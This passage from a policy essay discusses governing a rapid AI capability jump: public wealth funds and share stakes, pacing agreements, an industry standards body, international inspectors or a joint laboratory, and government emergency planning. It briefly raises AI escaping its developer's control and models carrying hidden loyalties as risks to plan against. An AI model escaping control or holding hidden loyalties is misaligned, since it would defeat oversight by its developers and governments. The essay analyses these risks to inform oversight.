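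The fund could give to nonprofits, help workers affected by AI or pay people directly. But Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the board doesn't have to make the additions, and that Anthropic hasn't explained in detail how it will govern the fund. The fund would be a wholly owned subsidiary, so the company might end up overseeing whether it keeps its own promise. A contract could at least give outsiders the right to sue.

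### A public stake in AI companies

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Senator Sanders went much further in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June. Every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue enough new shares for a public fund to own half of it. If the company later issued more shares, the fund would receive an equal number, which would keep its stake at half.

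The bill covers makers of AI chips and advanced robots as well as model developers, so a company couldn't escape it by moving from software into factories. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations. The fund would receive a proportional number of shares of every class, which would weaken special voting shares like those Anthropic's founders hold. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit.

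The table shows what different arrangements would pay each person if one company distributed all its profits. It assumes 340 million Americans, 8.2 billion people worldwide and world output of $120 trillion.

| Company's annual profit | 5% stake, per American | 50% stake, per American | Windfall Clause, per American | Windfall Clause, per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $150 | $1,500 | $26 | $1 |
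| $3 trillion | $440 | $4,400 | $1,100 | $45 |
| $30 trillion | $4,400 | $44,000 | $33,000 | $1,400 |

Even the first row requires a profit about 15 times Anthropic's current annual revenue. In the last row, a 50% stake would give each American enough to live on. The Windfall Clause would pay nearly as much if only Americans received the money, but sharing it with everyone in the world would give each person $1,400.

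Sen. Bernie Sanders expects his fund to do well much sooner. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American over $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. To cover it without selling shares, the fund would need the companies to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, because private shareholders would get the other half. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent more than they took in.

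Payments from public funds also depend on politics. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's legislature and governor set the amount each year, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the full sum.

TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. It adds that Norway's fund, which Sanders admires, owns at most 10% of any listed company. Other critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

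Meanwhile, the Trump administration has bought shares in companies without a general law. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) counts deals with more than two dozen companies and reports that the government's Intel stake is now worth five times what it paid. Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership but complain that the public has had almost no part in these decisions.

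### Why owning shares may not be enough

A share is a legal claim, so its value depends on the courts that enforce it. Suppose the public owns half of a company whose factories double every month, and the directors reinvest every dollar. Citizens then own a fortune on paper but receive nothing. If the public's representatives vote for a dividend and the managers ignore the vote, the government has to sue to enforce it.

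In the early months the government would win, because police could freeze the company's accounts or cut off its power. A court can issue a temporary order within weeks, as one did in Anthropic's suit against the Defense Department. But that dispute was still unsettled after eight months, and in the earlier example a company with $1 trillion of self-reproducing capital passed the rest of the world in under nine months. By the time the courts settled the case, the company might be making most of the country's goods and running the systems the police used. The Windfall Clause and Anthropic's fund have the same problem.

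Votes are more useful than dividends because the public could use them before the company became too powerful for the courts to control. Directors chosen by the public could insist on slower expansion, or tell the government what the company was using internally. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes a proposal for "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety, and contrasts them with non-voting shares that would only pay citizens.

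The TVA in Kim's title is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned company that runs dams and power stations. Congress refused to lease a federal dam to Henry Ford in the 1920s and later made the dam part of the TVA. A government that owned the electricity supply could physically withhold power from an AI company, at least until the company built its own power stations.

Public control would create its own danger, because one person could gain control of the public's votes. Sanders's bill is meant to keep the president from controlling the commission by allowing commissioners to be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Eleven days after he introduced it, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent for that kind of protection. A president who could dismiss the commissioners at will might control half the votes in every large American AI company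 without seizing any of them.

### Agreements to slow down

A slower jump would give every other check more time to work. In the earlier example, a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law while AI advances at ten times today's pace. In that time, AI would make 15 years of progress at today's pace. If an agreement held companies to twice today's pace, AI would make only three years of progress before the law passed.

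The idea gained support during 2026. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July, and Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise to give evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay.

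Evaluators with this access could spot a jump much sooner than a regulator that reads quarterly summaries. But they couldn't stop one, and a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. The evaluators might also be unable to tell the public what they found, since Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the speed of the company's research.

OpenAI has focused on AI that improves itself, and asked the US government to lead a global effort to set standards for such systems, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Altman also told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. But a standard needs a number that someone can check, and METR could only estimate Anthropic's speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a limit of twice the old pace might stop a company that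 was complying and miss one that was well over the limit.

Companies also have little reason to slow down alone. If the leader halves its pace and its rivals don't, it loses its lead and the jump happens elsewhere. If they agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law unless the government approves. Sanders's public fund might not help, because his bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave.

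A law could bind every American company at once. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Common Dreams, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Opponents of a pause argue that China would get superintelligence first. The statistician Will Fithian would stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. Until China agreed, though, the United States would lose some of its lead.

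### A standards body run by the leading developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reported the details nine days later, citing unnamed sources. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders haven't decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

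SAFA would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Nearly every broker that deals with the public has to join FINRA, which can fine or expel members, and a federal agency oversees its rules. SAFA would have no government oversight, and Stan notes that nobody has said how it would enforce its standards. If membership were voluntary, a company that expected to win could leave.

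Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Meta and Nvidia also oppose SAFA, arguing that it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors, according to Infobae. Zuckerberg would rather have each company take responsibility for its own products. The concern about competition has some merit, because testing takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. SAFA's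 founders would also help decide which models count as "frontier" and what their makers must do.

Both objectors have commercial interests too. Meta is trying to catch up with the three founders, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. 李 adds that Meta and many developers of open models probably wouldn't face the first assessments, though they might later if their models became capable enough. A regulator with an independent board could reduce the risk of favouritism by basing requirements on what a model can do and by paying for small developers' tests.

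### Inspectors or a joint laboratory

National limits and voluntary standards can't bind foreign competitors. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Most proposals for international control call for either inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency or a joint laboratory like CERN. Altman included both among the ways the race could end.

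The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programs but doesn't build reactors or bombs itself. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. If they find cheating, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and other governments failed to stop it from testing a bomb nearly four years later, in October 2006.

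AI inspectors would have to verify where the chips are, what their owners are using them for, and how capable the resulting models are. Counting chips is the easiest part, because few companies make advanced ones and large data centres are easy to see. Finding out how the chips are being used is harder, since the same machines can run research and serve customers. Inspectors would also need to examine models before companies used them internally, because an audit just before release could come months after a jump had begun.

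Better software would make inspections less reliable. If efficiency improved a thousandfold, 100 chips could do work that once needed 100,000, and a company could hide them in an ordinary office. Sanders's bill uses a computing threshold to decide which models it covers, and the Treasury would adjust that threshold once a year. If software improved at ten times today's pace, the threshold would be more than four times too high a month after an adjustment.

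A joint laboratory would bring the leading developers into one organisation. Infobae explains that they would then no longer compete, which would remove their incentive to release ever more powerful systems without enough safety checks. Member countries could share the laboratory's models, so none would have to fear that another member had a better one. Non-members might still fear that members had better models, and the laboratory would need inspectors to make sure nobody was secretly building a rival system.

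| | Inspectorate | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds frontier AI | Competing companies | One organisation for all members |
| What someone must verify | Every large data centre and how its owner uses it | The laboratory's own work, and the absence of secret projects elsewhere |
| How it could fail | A company hides a project, or a state expels the inspectors | A faction or the host country takes control |
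| Main remaining check | Rivals with comparable AI | The laboratory's internal rules |

The joint laboratory could concentrate power more than any company does today. CERN's member states each have one vote on its council, and the laboratory publishes its results. It can be this open because nobody can use its findings to take over a government. A joint AI laboratory would have to keep its best models secret, and no comparable developer would be able to check them for hidden loyalties.

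Voting rules could spread control. If nine countries ran the laboratory and seven had to approve each new use of its AI, any three could block a dangerous use. They could also block a useful one, or the members could take so long to agree that one of them left. A country hosting the data centres could seize them with troops and ignore the votes, unless members had put essential parts of the system in several countries.

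The nuclear precedent also shows how hard it is to negotiate once one side is ahead. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them banned and destroyed first. The talks failed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't open until 1957.

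Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to verify an agreement before anyone has signed one. They cite, among other work, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, whose six contributors include Kokotajlo. They cite it again when they suggest that governments clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. Inspections would make such deterrence, including the threat of sabotage, less likely to start a war by mistake. A country that opened its data centres to inspectors could also show that it had stayed within the agreed limits, so deterrence could aim to enforce those limits rather than to destroy a rival's industry.

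### What governments could prepare now

Many of the preparations Chan and colleagues propose don't require an international agreement. They want governments and outside auditors to receive standard figures on how much research AI does, how fast software efficiency is improving, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. These figures would help to estimate r and detect a jump. Independent experts could also test models before companies used them internally, or work permanently inside the companies, as government supervisors do in large American banks.

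Governments could limit a jump that had already begun by capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or by letting companies continue only if they met safety conditions. Officials could also arrange with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs, which would be much less disruptive than cutting the power to a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks. Pausing jobs this way would work best while the AI company rented its chips, because the operator could refuse the company's orders.

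Emergency plans would cover sudden job losses, international crises and AI that had escaped its developer's control. A plan could specify who decides whether an emergency exists, what money is available, and when any special powers expire. Before the 2008 bank rescue, American officials had planned how to spend the money, but Congress had to write the limits on their powers while the crisis was under way.

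Courts, legislatures and civil society would need good AI of their own to check a government or company that had similar systems. Chan and colleagues suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to systems that could help them detect, document and challenge unlawful uses of AI. A newspaper might use one to compare millions of official decisions and find that an agency was targeting the president's opponents. Access wouldn't help much if a company or president could end it at will, so these institutions might need several suppliers and some computing power of their own.

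### The case against acting early

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. But if that delay also reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 14,000, it would save more lives than it lost, on average. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. A delay that only let a less careful developer take the lead could both postpone the benefits and increase the risk of catastrophe.

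Early rules can also entrench whoever helps write them. Today's leading companies have the staff to attend every consultation, and they know more about the technology than officials. Powers to slow AI research carry the risk of favouritism that Chan and colleagues warn about, because the few officials who could stop a dangerous project could also decide which competitor wins.

The jump may also never come. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change society over decades, a permanent licensing system or a merged laboratory could hold back ordinary competition for years to guard against something that never happens. Even if a jump did come, rules written early might not suit it, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act was a poor fit for ChatGPT.

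Advance rules can avoid much of this cost by taking effect only under specified conditions. The Windfall Clause costs a company nothing while its profits stay ordinary, and a legislature could pass a limit on automated research that applied only above a stated pace. But someone has to determine when research has reached that pace, and the company with the best evidence would have the most to lose by providing it. A legislature could require the company to prove that it was still below the limit, and suspend its largest research runs if it couldn't. That would catch a jump sooner, but with today's measurement error it would also suspend runs at some companies that were still below the limit.
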